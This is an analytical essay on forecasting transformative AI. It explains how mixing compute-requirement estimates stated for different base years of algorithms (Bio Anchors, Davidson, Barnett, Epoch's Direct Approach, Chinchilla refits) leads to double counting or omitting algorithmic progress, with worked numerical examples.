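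If algorithms did improve ninefold between 2020 and 2022, the better split accounts for between a quarter and a half of that gain in OOMs. Other changes, such as better optimisers and data, must account for the remaining factor of 3.0 to 5.5. At the growth rates in the illustrative calculation, a forecaster who double counted only the better split would put the date two to five months too early.

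### Real progress and better measurement

An estimated compute requirement can fall because developers learned to train models with less compute, or because researchers corrected an earlier overestimate. Only the first is algorithmic progress. A forecaster can tell them apart by asking whether anyone could train a given model with fewer FLOP after the change than before.

The move from Kaplan's split of compute between parameters and training tokens to Chinchilla's passes this test, even though much of the gap between the two laws came from a counting choice. The mistake in the 2020 analysis had led developers to train large models on one or two tokens per parameter, and correcting it let them reach the same loss with less compute after 2022.

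Epoch's refit fails the test because DeepMind had already trained Chinchilla at 20 tokens per parameter, and the refit only brought the formula into line with that choice. But it did change what forecasters calculate from the formula, and its effect on a compute requirement is far larger than its effect on GPT-3.

The Direct Approach shows how large the effect can be. Its median threshold is a model that an ideal judge needs about 106 tokens to detect. On average, each token of human text gives the judge evidence equal to the gap between the model's loss and the floor E. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be nine-to-one sure needs ln 9, or 2.2, units of evidence, so the gap has to be about 2.2/106 = 0.021. The cheapest run that reaches this gap takes:

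| Constants | Compute requirement |
|---|---|
| Published | 5.0×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Unrounded | 2.8×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Epoch's refit | 5.0×10²⁸ FLOP |

The refit cuts the requirement by a factor of 100 without any change in how developers train models. The difference is much larger than for GPT-3 because the forecast extrapolates far, and the constants determine how steeply compute rises as the gap closes. Halving the gap takes 88 times as much compute with the unrounded constants and 49 times as much with the refit.

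The hundredfold figure is uncertain. In the part of the Chinchilla study that compared models on fixed budgets, the largest runs used 3×10²¹ FLOP, seven to nine orders of magnitude less than these requirements. Besiroglu and colleagues also give a standard error of 0.03 for E, which is larger than the gap of 0.021. In a separate account of the refit, they list Epoch's own estimate of the compute needed to replace human researchers among the results that relied on the old constants, and say many of those results may need revising.

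A forecaster can turn this correction into a base-year error in two ways. Someone who compares a 2022 requirement of 5×10³⁰ FLOP with a 2024 one of 5×10²⁸ FLOP might conclude that algorithms improved tenfold a year. Someone else might label the lower figure "2024 algorithms" because the refit appeared in 2024, and start the multiplier there. That omits two years of progress, since the runs behind the refit date from 2022. At threefold progress a year, the omission makes the forecast about ten months too late. The correct approach is to use the lower requirement, keep 2022 as its base year and leave the multiplier unchanged. At the same growth rates, the hundredfold correction moves the forecast 1.7 years earlier, about twice the shift caused by a two-year overlap.

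Researchers continue to find problems with how people fit these laws. Xu and colleagues studied the method most developers use, which is to train models of different sizes on the same compute budget and fit a parabola to their losses. They estimate that for Llama 3's largest model this method gave a token count about 60% too high, which wasted 6.5% of the training compute, or about $1.4 million. On the original Chinchilla data, the waste was 37.9% before they removed unreliable data points and 12.5% afterwards. Wasting 37.9% means using 1.6 times the compute needed, the same factor as GPT-3's saving on the refit, so two analyses of the same runs can differ by as much as the improvement a forecaster is trying to measure.

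### What the law contains and what it leaves out

A compute requirement estimated from the Chinchilla law already reflects every method in the training recipe, including those that were several years old at the time. A forecaster can add the gains from later improvements to the recipe without double counting.

| Ingredient | In the Chinchilla recipe | Improvements a forecaster may credit |
|---|---|---|
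| Architecture | Dense Transformer, built like Gopher | Mixture-of-experts models and later designs |
| Optimiser | AdamW, for Chinchilla itself | Optimisers that reach the same loss in fewer steps |
| Size-to-data ratio | About 20 tokens per parameter | Very little |
| Data | MassiveText | Cleaner text and better mixtures of sources |
| Post-training | None | Training on human feedback or on tasks with checkable answers |

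The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. DeepMind used Adam for Gopher and switched to AdamW for Chinchilla. In tests on models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW gave a lower loss than Adam. The Chinchilla recipe includes this improvement, but the GPT-3 calculation does not, because it changes only the ratio of model size to training data.

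The better ratio was a one-off gain. Once developers train near the best split, they can save only the few per cent that Xu and colleagues found for Llama 3. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that many developers now deliberately go far past 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Those developers therefore need more training FLOP to reach a given loss than the minimum calculated from the law.

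Whether a scaling law already contains a gain depends more on how its models were trained than on when the idea was published, as mixture-of-experts models show. These models send each token through only some of their parameters, which reduces the compute needed to train a large model. Hoffmann and colleagues cite several that other teams had published by 2021, but they fitted their own law only to dense models, so it omits this gain. A forecaster who credits only ideas published after 2022 would also omit it, and the forecast date for transformative AI would be slightly too late. Hoffmann and colleagues also note that the benefit seems to shrink for very large models, so its size at the scale of transformative AI is uncertain.

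Xu and colleagues list later papers that extend the Chinchilla formula to cover several of these ingredients, adding terms for data quality, data mixtures, repeated data, optimisers and mixture-of-experts designs. The added terms show which effects the original formula leaves out, but not how much compute any of them saves at the scale of a transformative model.

Post-training is harder to count because the law only estimates how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Post-training can make the model much more useful without improving its text prediction. A forecaster can count it only by assuming that a model with good post-training can be transformative with less accurate text prediction. The Direct Approach sets its threshold by how closely a model matches human text, so this assumption lowers the threshold, and the forecaster should state it separately from the multiplier.

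### What "2020 algorithms" means

So far, "2020 algorithms" has meant the methods developers actually used in 2020. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses the phrase more broadly. In a note, he says he imagines giving the experts of 2020 about two to five years to experiment with the new quantity of compute and design a training run. This allowance is reasonable, because nobody in 2020 had experience with runs near the size he was considering.

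Experts with that much time would probably have found the better split. Kaplan and colleagues' paper appeared in January 2020 and the Chinchilla paper in March 2022, 26 months later, which is close to the short end of Davidson's range. The experiments also needed little compute, since the largest fixed-budget run used about 1% as much as GPT-3.

The experts of 2020 had studied this question and got it wrong. If Pearce and Song are right, the experts' error came largely from working with small models, where embeddings are a big share of the parameters. The problem disappears as models grow, so experts experimenting with far more compute would probably have noticed it.

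On this reading, the 2020 baseline already includes some of the progress made between 2020 and 2022, so the overlap is smaller. If developers' actual methods improved ninefold over those two years and the baseline includes the better split, the improvement since the baseline is between 3.0-fold and 5.5-fold, depending on the constants. A forecaster who combines a Chinchilla requirement with a multiplier that starts from this baseline double counts only that smaller improvement, which makes the forecast date five to eight months too early instead of ten.

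This only works if the multiplier uses the same definition. Many estimates of algorithmic progress compare the compute that real models needed to reach the same performance, so they count the switch to the better split as progress made after 2020. Combining such an estimate with a requirement that uses Davidson's definition counts the better split twice, even though both figures are labelled "2020". The double counting gets worse if the experts would have found other improvements in their two to five years.

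Davidson estimates that algorithmic efficiency is already doubling roughly once a year. At that pace it improves 32-fold, or 1.5 OOMs, in five years. If the experts of 2020 would have found every improvement the field made in those five years, and effective compute is growing by 0.7 OOMs a year, counting all of the improvements twice would bring a forecast forward by about 2.1 years.

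## Pooling estimates with different base years

No method of estimating the compute requirement is reliable enough to use alone, so forecasters often pool several estimates, weighting each and combining them into one probability distribution. They then apply one projection of algorithmic progress to the result. That projection starts in a single year, so it can be correct for every estimate only if they all have the same base year.

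All six of Cotra's hypotheses in Bio Anchors assume 2020 algorithms, so they share a base year. Double counting becomes a problem when a forecaster adds an estimate from a later source.

### How the start year determines the bias

Suppose a forecaster pools a compute requirement for 2020 algorithms with one for 2022 algorithms without converting them to the same base year. A multiplier for algorithmic progress that starts in 2020 is correct for the 2020 estimate but double counts two years of progress for the 2022 estimate, which makes the pooled date too early. Starting the multiplier in 2022 instead omits two years of progress for the 2020 estimate, which makes the pooled date too late.

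The simplest pooled figure is a weighted average of the logarithms of the requirements. Its error, in OOMs, is:

error = r × (average base year − start year)

Here r is algorithmic progress in OOMs per year, and the average base year uses the same weights as the pooled estimate. A positive error means the forecaster has double counted progress, and a negative error means the forecaster has omitted some.

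If three estimates assume 2020 algorithms and one assumes 2024 algorithms, and all four have equal weight, their average base year is 2021. If algorithms improve threefold a year, counting progress from 2020 understates the pooled compute requirement by 0.48 OOMs, and counting it from 2024 overstates the requirement by 1.43 OOMs. Adding another estimate can change the average base year, so a start year that was right for the original pool can become wrong.

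### A worked example

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy gives a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* gives a central range of 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms.

Barnett chose his range by judgement, using a chart that relates training compute to the length of text over which a model passes for human. The chart has a separate line for each slowdown factor. A reader first decides how long a text Chinchilla can reason through coherently. Someone who thinks it can do so for a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown of at least 10 but less than 50. The reader then follows the matching line up to the length of a scientific paper and reads off the training compute.

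Barnett gave a range but no central estimate in that post, so this section uses the range's logarithmic midpoint, 10³²·⁵ FLOP. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, two years of it amount to 0.95 OOMs. The table lists the compute requirements as powers of ten, and the estimates are weighted equally.

| | Davidson | Barnett | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 36 | 32.5 | 34.25 |
| Both with 2020 algorithms | 36 | 33.45 | 34.73 |
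| Both with 2022 algorithms | 35.05 | 32.5 | 33.77 |

Averaging the estimates without converting them to a common base year gives a requirement of 1.8×10³⁴ FLOP. The correct figure is 5.3×10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about three times as high, and 5.9×10³³ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, about a third as high. The unconverted average would be correct only for 2021 algorithms, midway between the two base years.

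At the growth rates in the illustrative calculation above, the correct pooled date is 2030.1. The unconverted average gives 2029.7 with a 2020 start and 2030.5 with a 2022 start, about five months too early and too late, respectively. The error would be larger in Davidson's own model, where dates respond more strongly to the requirement. When he lowered the median requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, his median date moved from 2043.3 to 2033.7, about 1.9 years per OOM. At that rate, an error of 0.48 OOMs moves the date by 11 months.

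A commenter on Barnett's post entered his figures of 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ FLOP into Davidson's model and got dates of 2029 and 2044. The model labels that input as the requirement with 2020 algorithms, but Barnett's figures assume 2022 algorithms, and the commenter mentioned no conversion. If the model counts software progress from 2020, as that label implies, both dates are too early. At Davidson's slow rate, two years of progress amounts to only 0.24 OOMs, and the commenter's dates move by about three years for each OOM, so the error would be about nine months.

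A swap in the other direction omits algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (May 2023), Barnett wrote that the Bio Anchors distribution "can easily be used in its place", referring to the Direct Approach distribution in Epoch's forecasting model. Both are distributions over FLOP, so the model would accept either. But unless the model also starts counting progress in 2020, as Bio Anchors does, it would leave out the progress made between 2020 and its own start year.

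Barnett's essay also provides a small check on the conversion method. Its distribution is centred near 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, which looks half an OOM lower than the midpoint of his range for 2022. One year of threefold progress accounts for almost exactly that difference. Both figures are rough, so the close match is partly luck, but without the conversion a forecaster might conclude that Barnett had changed his mind.

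### Pooling whole distributions

An average of logarithms gives one number, but a forecast needs a distribution. The usual approach is a mixture, or linear pool, which assigns each outcome the weighted average of its probabilities under the separate estimates. To simulate an equal mixture of Davidson and Barnett, a forecaster picks one of the two at random in each run, with equal probability, and draws a requirement from that estimate's distribution.

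A wrong base year shifts only some of a mixture's components, so it affects the mixture unevenly. Suppose each distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs, the width Barnett gave in his 2023 essay. The table shows when effective compute reaches the requirement at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the mixture.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
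|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to one base year | 2026.5 | 2030.1 | 2033.7 |
| Unconverted, 2020 start | 2025.9 | 2029.7 | 2033.5 |
| Unconverted, 2021 start | 2026.3 | 2030.1 | 2033.9 |
| Unconverted, 2022 start | 2026.7 | 2030.5 | 2034.3 |

With a 2020 start, the 10th percentile is eight months too early, the median five months and the 90th percentile two months. The 10th percentile moves most because only Barnett's component is misplaced, and it supplies about four-fifths of the probability density there but only a fifth near the 90th. With a 2022 start, Davidson's component is misplaced instead, so the late tail moves most. A 2021 start gives the right median, but the distribution is too wide because the two components are misplaced in opposite directions.

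Converted to 2020 algorithms, the mixture gives a 7% probability that 10³⁰ FLOP would be enough, compared with 11% without conversion. This difference in the early tail matters to anyone planning for an early arrival. At 10³⁹ FLOP the probabilities are much closer, at 90% and 91%. The probability that effective compute reaches the requirement before 2030 is 49% with conversion and 54% without it. Discarding dates before October 2026 changes these to 42% and 45%.

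The result also depends on how wide each component is. Davidson took his distribution from Bio Anchors, and it is much wider than Barnett's. If his component has a standard deviation of 5 OOMs instead of 3, the missing conversion moves the 10th percentile of the requirement by 0.6 OOMs instead of 0.8, and the 90th by 0.1 instead of 0.2.

Statisticians disagree about whether a mixture, also called a linear pool, is the best way to pool estimates. *Forecast combinations (2022)*, a review of 50 years of research, notes that a mixture can have fat tails and several peaks even when every component is a bell curve. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) argues that if each expert's range is about the right width, the mixture is too wide. An alternative covered in the review is to average the experts' percentiles, so that the pooled 10th percentile is the average of their 10th percentiles.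 In the example with equal standard deviations, this gives a range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 10³⁰·⁹ to 10³⁸·⁶ FLOP, compared with 10³⁰·⁵ to 10³⁸·⁹ for the mixture. With averaged percentiles, the base-year error makes every percentile wrong by 0.48 OOMs.

### Converting before pooling

A forecaster can avoid the error by converting the estimates first:

1. Record the base year and the target of each estimate. The target is the kind of AI that the compute is supposed to produce.
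2. Choose one common year.
3. Convert each estimate to that year by moving its whole distribution. An estimate that is two years older than the common year moves down by two years of progress, and one that is two years newer moves up by the same amount.
4. Weight the converted distributions and pool them.
5. Start the progress multiplier in the common year.
6. Carry the uncertainty in the conversion rate through to the forecast date.

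*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress in two ways, as the fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. Only the first can directly convert a compute requirement from one base year to another. To use the second, a forecaster would also need to know how much extra compute would produce the same rise in capability.

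The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain even when it measures the right thing. Ho and colleagues' unrounded confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means that two years of progress reduce the compute needed by a factor of between 3.2 and 40. The pooled average for Davidson and Barnett, stated for 2020 algorithms, would then be between 10³⁴·⁵ and 10³⁵·⁰⁵ FLOP. The unconverted average of 10³⁴·²⁵ is below this range. Even an uncertain conversion is better than leaving it out, which amounts to assuming that algorithms didn't improve at all between 2020 and 2022.

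Over two years, this uncertainty adds little to the width of the forecast. Its standard deviation is about 0.3 OOMs, which increases the standard deviation of a component from 3 OOMs to only 3.01. Over six years, the uncertainty would have a standard deviation of about 0.8 OOMs and increase the component's to 3.1.

A simulation can still handle the uncertainty wrongly by drawing one rate for the conversion and a separate one for the projection. Suppose the common year is 2020. The forecaster raises Barnett's requirement by two years of progress, then projects from 2020. Progress between 2020 and 2022 enters both steps and should cancel. But if a run draws the slowest rate in Ho and colleagues' interval for the conversion and the fastest for the projection, Barnett's requirement falls by a net 7.5 OOMs by 2030, whereas eight years of progress at the fastest rate would lower it by only 6.4.

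The solution is to draw the rate for 2020 to 2022 once in each run and use it in both places. A forecaster who thinks progress has since sped up can draw a separate rate for later years. With this method, the choice of common year does not affect the forecast date.

### Differences that conversion leaves

Davidson's and Barnett's published central estimates differ by 3.5 OOMs. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, converting both estimates to the same base year narrows the gap by 0.95 OOMs, leaving more than 2.5. The conversion would narrow it less if "2020 algorithms" includes the extra years of experiments that Davidson allows the experts of 2020.

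Part of the remaining gap exists because the two estimates have different targets. Davidson's figure is for AI that could readily perform essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Barnett's 2023 essay defines transformative AI by its effects on the world, such as gross world product rising to more than 130% of its previous peak, which might happen before AI can do every cognitive task. When Davidson adapted Bio Anchors, which is also about transformative AI, he assumed that his harder target needs 1 OOM more compute. Subtracting that from his figure leaves a gap of about 1.5 OOMs.

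Pooling the two estimates without adjusting for the target introduces an error about as large as the base-year error, and changing the start year can't correct it. With both estimates converted to 2020 algorithms and to Barnett's target, the pooled average falls from 10³⁴·⁷ to 10³⁴·² FLOP. This is almost the same as the unconverted average because the two errors nearly cancel in this example, so correcting only one of them would give a less accurate result than correcting neither.

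The method of Barnett and Besiroglu also yields an upper bound, while Davidson's median is a best guess. Epoch AI's correction for this would lower 10³²·⁵ by 2.1 OOMs, to about 10³⁰·⁴. That is more than twice the base-year conversion, and it widens the gap between the two estimates. But Barnett presents his range as a central estimate, so applying the correction to it might correct for the same thing twice. He also suggests adding perhaps 2 OOMs because the scaling law comes from ordinary internet text, and scientific reasoning may be harder to learn. This addition would roughly cancel Epoch AI's correction.

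Davidson's distribution is a slightly modified version of the one in Bio Anchors, so a forecaster who pools Cotra, Davidson and Barnett equally gives two-thirds of the weight to Cotra's six hypotheses. With 2020 algorithms and the same target, the pooled average is then 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP, compared with 10³⁴·² if Cotra and Davidson together get half the weight. Some sources have also already lowered the probability of small compute requirements because AI has not yet transformed the world. Davidson notes in a footnote that Bio Anchors had done this. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, he left its distribution unchanged when he discarded implausible runs from his own simulation.

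### Pooling dates instead of requirements

A forecaster can avoid mixed base years by turning each estimate into a date and then pooling the dates. Epoch AI did this in a January 2023 literature review of AI forecasts. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each one's assumptions and methods were to be essentially right. Their weights for Bio Anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83 and averaged 0.50. The next highest average was 0.28, for a model that starts from how long AI research has gone on without success.

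Epoch fitted a smooth curve to each model's published probabilities and took their weighted average for each year, which gave a median arrival date for transformative AI of 2089. For judgement-based forecasts, Epoch took the geometric mean of the odds instead, because each forecaster had already considered all the evidence. The median was then 2045. Epoch warned that the forecasts define transformative AI differently, and that the pooled dates depend on the weights and even more on the averaging method.

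Pooling dates has the advantage that each model keeps its own requirement, growth rates and start year. But an error in one model still shifts the pooled result in proportion to that model's weight. If Bio Anchors had started its multiplier too early, making all its dates a year too early, the pooled median would be about seven months too early. The error would also be harder to find, because a date doesn't show which base year produced it. Correcting it would require rerunning the original model.

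The same error can also enter a pooled estimate more than once. One of the judgement forecasts was Cotra's own 2022 update, which used the Bio Anchors model with revised inputs, and staff who gave more weight to the model tended to give more weight to her update. When Sevilla shared *Literature review of TAI timelines* (2023) on a forum, one reader wished it were easier to tell how independent the forecasts were.

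Another reader, Daniel Eth, questioned the linear average itself. One of the five models forecasts when researchers could simulate a whole human brain, which is a different route to transformative AI from training a large model. If either route would be enough, the pooled figure should be the probability that at least one succeeds. The review gives Bio Anchors a 47% chance by 2050 and brain simulation 25%. These average to 36%, but they combine to 60% if the two are independent. Sevilla replied that many of the other models already include brain simulation implicitly. Eth's objection doesn't apply to pooling Davidson and Barnett, because both estimate what it would take to train a large model with deep learning, so their figures are alternative estimates of nearly the same thing.

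## Updating an old forecast on new results

A forecaster can double count progress even with a single estimate of the compute requirement. A forecast made in 2020 already assumes that algorithms will improve in 2021 and 2022. If the forecaster lowers the 2020 requirement because of an improvement made in those years but still projects algorithmic progress from 2020, the forecast counts part of the improvement twice, once as a prediction and once as a result, and predicts too early a date.

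### Expected progress and surprises

According to Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, Bio Anchors implies a date of 2050 if the requirement is about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the requirement halves every 2.5 years, it falls 1.7-fold by 2022, to 5.7×10³⁵ FLOP. Suppose algorithms actually improve fivefold over those two years (an invented figure, lower than the ninefold gain in the earlier examples). The 2022 requirement is then 2×10³⁵ FLOP, which is 2.9 times lower than the forecast had predicted. Only this 2.9-fold difference should change the date.

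A forecaster double counts if they divide 10³⁶ by five but still label the result "2020 algorithms" and keep halving it from 2020. This applies the expected 1.7-fold gain twice.

The effect on the date depends on how fast effective compute is growing when it reaches the requirement. Davidson notes that in Bio Anchors, spending on the largest run grows by only 3% a year once it reaches about $200 billion. Effective compute then grows by about 0.25 OOMs a year, almost entirely from cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

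| | Requirement in 2022 | Requirement in 2030 | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 5.7×10³⁵ | 6.3×10³⁴ | 2050.0 |
| Observed gain to 2022, then projection from 2022 | 2.0×10³⁵ | 2.2×10³⁴ | 2048.2 |
| Lower 2020 requirement, projection still from 2020 | 1.1×10³⁵ | 1.3×10³⁴ | 2047.2 |

An updated forecast should replace projected algorithmic progress with observed progress up to today, then project from today. In the example, this changes the base year to 2022. The forecast moves 1.8 years earlier, and double counting would have moved it another 11 months earlier.

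New results can also show slower progress than the forecast assumed. If algorithms had improved only 1.3-fold by 2022, the requirement would be 7.7×10³⁵ FLOP, higher than the original forecast predicted for that year, and the forecast date should move about six months later. A forecaster who divides the 2020 requirement by 1.3 would instead move it five months earlier. Someone who makes this mistake will treat every published improvement as a reason to expect transformative AI sooner, even when progress is slower than expected.

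A fivefold gain in two years also suggests that algorithms are improving faster than the forecast assumed. If the forecaster expects this pace, about 2.2-fold a year, to continue without reaching a limit, the forecast date moves to about 2037. The faster pace applies only to the years after 2022, so it doesn't count the earlier gain again. But it needs its own evidence, because some gains, such as Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training data, can't be repeated.

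### The Chinchilla debate

On 31 March 2022, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* shared the Chinchilla paper on the AI Alignment Forum and said it presumably had implications for Bio Anchors. Commenters disagreed about whether the paper made the forecast date earlier or later.

Jacob Hilton, an AI researcher, argued that Chinchilla pushed Cotra's forecast later. Cotra had estimated that the data needed to train a model grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, and Chinchilla suggested that it grows in direct proportion. Someone who thinks a transformative model will be 100,000 times larger than the models of 2022 should expect it to need ten times more compute than Cotra's estimate implies, because 100,000 to the power 0.2 is 10. Hilton thought this would delay the date by a few years for anyone who trusted Cotra's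 neural-network hypotheses. At 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold increase takes about four years to make up.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, thought Chinchilla should make the forecasted date earlier overall, because developers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute than the earlier scaling laws implied.

nostalgebraist agreed with Kokotajlo about transformative AI itself, unless developers ran short of data, and with Hilton about what happens to the Bio Anchors date. Because Cotra fixes the size of the model to match the brain, her forecast gives no credit for a smaller model that performs as well. If developers have to train a brain-sized model on more data, the requirement rises.

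The new scaling law raises the compute required for a model of a given size but lowers the compute required for a given performance. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* pointed out that, by this law, a model the size of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, should have used 17.2 times as much compute as Gopher did. But a developer who only wanted to match Gopher's loss could have used between a quarter and a half of its compute, depending on the constants in the law.

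In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) chose the fixed size and took the lesson of Chinchilla to be "that we need more data than I might have thought".

A commenter objected that developers could still train models the old way, so discovering a better way could only bring the date forward. Another replied that the answer depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Chinchilla makes the date later if the brain got roughly the right amount of data for its size, and earlier if the forecaster has a particular loss in mind. The first commenter is right that a new option can't make training more expensive. But Cotra never estimated how well a brain-sized model would perform with too little data, so she could not assume the old way would be good enough.

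Commenters then debated whether the brain is a good guide to model size. One suggested that brains are short of data because an animal can get more only by living longer or taking in information faster. Evolution might have compensated with a larger brain, in which case a smaller model with plenty of data could match it. Another replied that model size multiplied by training time mostly predicts capability, and that a larger model learns faster from each new piece of data. He also thought the law described one type of network trained on one internet dataset and offered little evidence about brains.

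Kokotajlo had suggested in the earlier thread that Chinchilla should lower the estimated number of parameters. If data grows in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so 3.2 times fewer parameters would mean ten times less compute, enough to cancel Hilton's effect. By the Chinchilla formula, the run that matches GPT-3 with the least compute has 4 to 12 times fewer parameters than GPT-3 did. A reduction of 3.2 times is therefore plausible if brains are short of data in the way that GPT-3 was, but nobody in either thread showed that they are.

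The difference between expected progress and surprises matters on both sides of the debate. On Hilton's side, nostalgebraist noticed that Cotra had spread her probability over many powers, including direct proportion and faster growth, rather than committing to 0.8. If she had put half her probability on 0.8 and half on direct proportion, her average requirement in orders of magnitude would already include half of Hilton's tenfold increase, and Chinchilla should add only the other half, a factor of about three.

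Hilton replied to Kokotajlo that the effect depends on whether Chinchilla represents several years of progress "over and above what you would have expected". He thought it came nowhere near that. Estimates of how much compute the better split would have saved for GPT-3 support him. With Epoch's refitted constants, the saving was 1.6-fold, slightly less than the 1.7-fold gain that a 2.5-year halving predicts for the two years. With the published constants, it was 3.0-fold, which is 1.7 times the predicted gain, or about two extra years of progress at the pace Cotra assumed.

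However, the 1.7-fold prediction covers every algorithmic improvement made in those two years, not only Chinchilla. If the better split alone produced a 1.7-fold gain, any further gain from better data or optimisers was unexpected. If algorithms improved ninefold in total, they beat the prediction by a factor of 5.2, or nearly six extra years of progress at Cotra's pace. Hilton was probably right about the paper, but a forecaster has to compare the prediction with all the progress made in the same period.

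### What Cotra changed in 2022

By August 2022, Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability that it arrives by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated that this tripled the odds. Her evidence and reasoning since 2020 would therefore have to be three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

Her biggest reason was that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. She now thought AI that could automate most machine-learning research would be enough, because it could speed up the development of AI that automates the rest of science. This changes which AI system the compute requirement describes but leaves the requirement's base year unchanged. She also thought it more likely than before that developers could train such a model on short tasks, which would need less compute.

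For most of the new evidence, Cotra changed her forecast only to the extent that the results were surprising. Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, but her 2020 model already gave an 80% chance that scaling up existing methods would work, so she made only a modest update. For example, if progress would have visibly stalled within two years in a quarter of the other 20% of cases, seeing no stall raises the 80% to 84%. But some benchmark scores had risen faster than professional forecasters predicted, and she treated that as a reason to expect an earlier date.

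She also found that her 2020 figure for FLOP per dollar had been nearly ten times too low, partly because large buyers paid less for computation than she had assumed. She raised the starting point but left the growth rate alone because, as she understood it, the trend had roughly held. This is the right way to correct a measurement error. The corrected figure still describes 2020 prices, so the projection should still start in 2020. If the figure included improvements made after 2020, the projection would need to start later. In the example above, a ninefold correction would bring the date forward by nearly four years.

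A reader of Astral Codex Ten later observed that none of Cotra's changes simply increased the rate of algorithmic progress, the input that turned out to be furthest from reality. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* had asked her about the rate at the time, having heard that efficiency was doubling every year, which would mean a fourfold gain over the two years instead of 1.7-fold. Cotra did expect growing investment in research to speed up future progress, but that doesn't correct the progress she assumed between 2020 and 2022.

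Another commenter wondered whether the model fitted 2020 information too closely, and asked what a version built only on 2018 information would have predicted for 2020. A forecaster who runs this kind of test before revising a forecast can see how much of the recent progress is a surprise.

### Evidence from the absence of transformative AI

Developers have trained larger and larger models without producing a transformative one. This makes low compute requirements less likely, so a forecaster should move some probability towards higher ones. Counting this evidence twice makes the forecast date too late, whereas double counting algorithmic progress makes it too early.

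The error arises only when the first update lowers a probability without reducing it to zero, since applying the evidence again would leave a probability of zero unchanged. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to compute requirements that developers have nearly reached, and the absence of transformative AI halves the odds of those requirements. The probability falls to 11%, and applying the same evidence again lowers it to 6%.

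Davidson avoided this double counting by keeping the compute requirements from Bio Anchors, which Cotra had already adjusted. His simulation draws random values for each input and rejects any combination in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. It then keeps the compute requirement and redraws the other inputs. For example, if AI that can do every cognitive task requires 10³⁰ FLOP, and AI that can do 20% of them requires 8 OOMs less, GPT-3 should have been able to do that 20%. The simulation keeps the 10³⁰ FLOP requirement and draws a smaller gap. As a result, the median gap between the two levels of AI falls from 4 OOMs to 3.3.

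Davidson's choice leaves out some newer evidence, since Cotra could adjust only for training runs up to 2020. The largest run grew from about 3×10²³ FLOP in 2020 to 3×10²⁴ by the time he wrote. Updating on those later runs would not have been double counting, but it would have made little difference because very little of his distribution lies in that range. A bell curve centred on 10³⁶ FLOP with a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude has less than 1% of its probability there, even after allowing for better algorithms.

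Epoch AI applied the same kind of evidence to its Direct Approach requirements. Its model treats the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow. If developers are training models with F FLOP and the requirement is T, Epoch's description implies that the expected number of arrivals per year is:

rate = (F ÷ T)^0.3

The arrival rate of transformative AI is one per year when training runs reach the requirement, and it halves with each tenfold reduction in F. The forecaster multiplies each rate by the number of years that developers trained at that scale, then adds the results. Raising e to minus the total gives the probability that transformative AI has not arrived. Epoch used eight years of runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two years at 10²³ and one year at 10²⁵.

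This calculation compares training runs from different years with a requirement that Epoch states for 2023 algorithms. If the eleven years end in 2023, the runs of 10²³ FLOP date from about 2021 on average. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, those runs are equivalent to only 1.1×10²² FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The table shows the probability of seeing no transformative AI by 2023 for each requirement, with and without this conversion.

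| Requirement, 2023 algorithms | Runs as Epoch listed them | Runs converted to 2023 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 22% | 28% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 46% | 53% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 82% | 85% |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 95% | 96% |
| 10³² FLOP | 99% | 99% |

Without the conversion, the adjustment lowers the probability of small requirements too much and makes the forecast date too late. Both errors are small because the 10²⁵ FLOP runs provide most of the evidence and used roughly 2023 algorithms. The eight years at 10¹⁷ FLOP have almost no effect with or without the conversion.

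Converting compute to its equivalent with 2023 algorithms matters more when extending Epoch's calculation to newer runs. Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which converts to 4.5×10²⁷ FLOP. If the requirement is 10²⁸ FLOP, the chance of a year at that scale without transformative AI is 46%. Without the conversion, the chance is 67%, which leaves too much probability on low requirements and makes the forecast date for transformative AI too early.

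### Replacing an input

A forecaster can also update a forecast by replacing one input and rerunning the model. The result is what the model would have produced with that input from the start. This doesn't double count anything, provided the new input describes the same quantity over the same years.

Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute updated Cotra's model using forecasts made between June and October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters" with strong track records, predicted long-term risks and trends. Hadshar and the institute replaced Cotra's figures for hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress with the superforecasters' median predictions. The model then gave a 35% chance that developers could afford the necessary compute by 2070, and 60% by 2100. With Cotra's own inputs, it had given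 46% by 2050.

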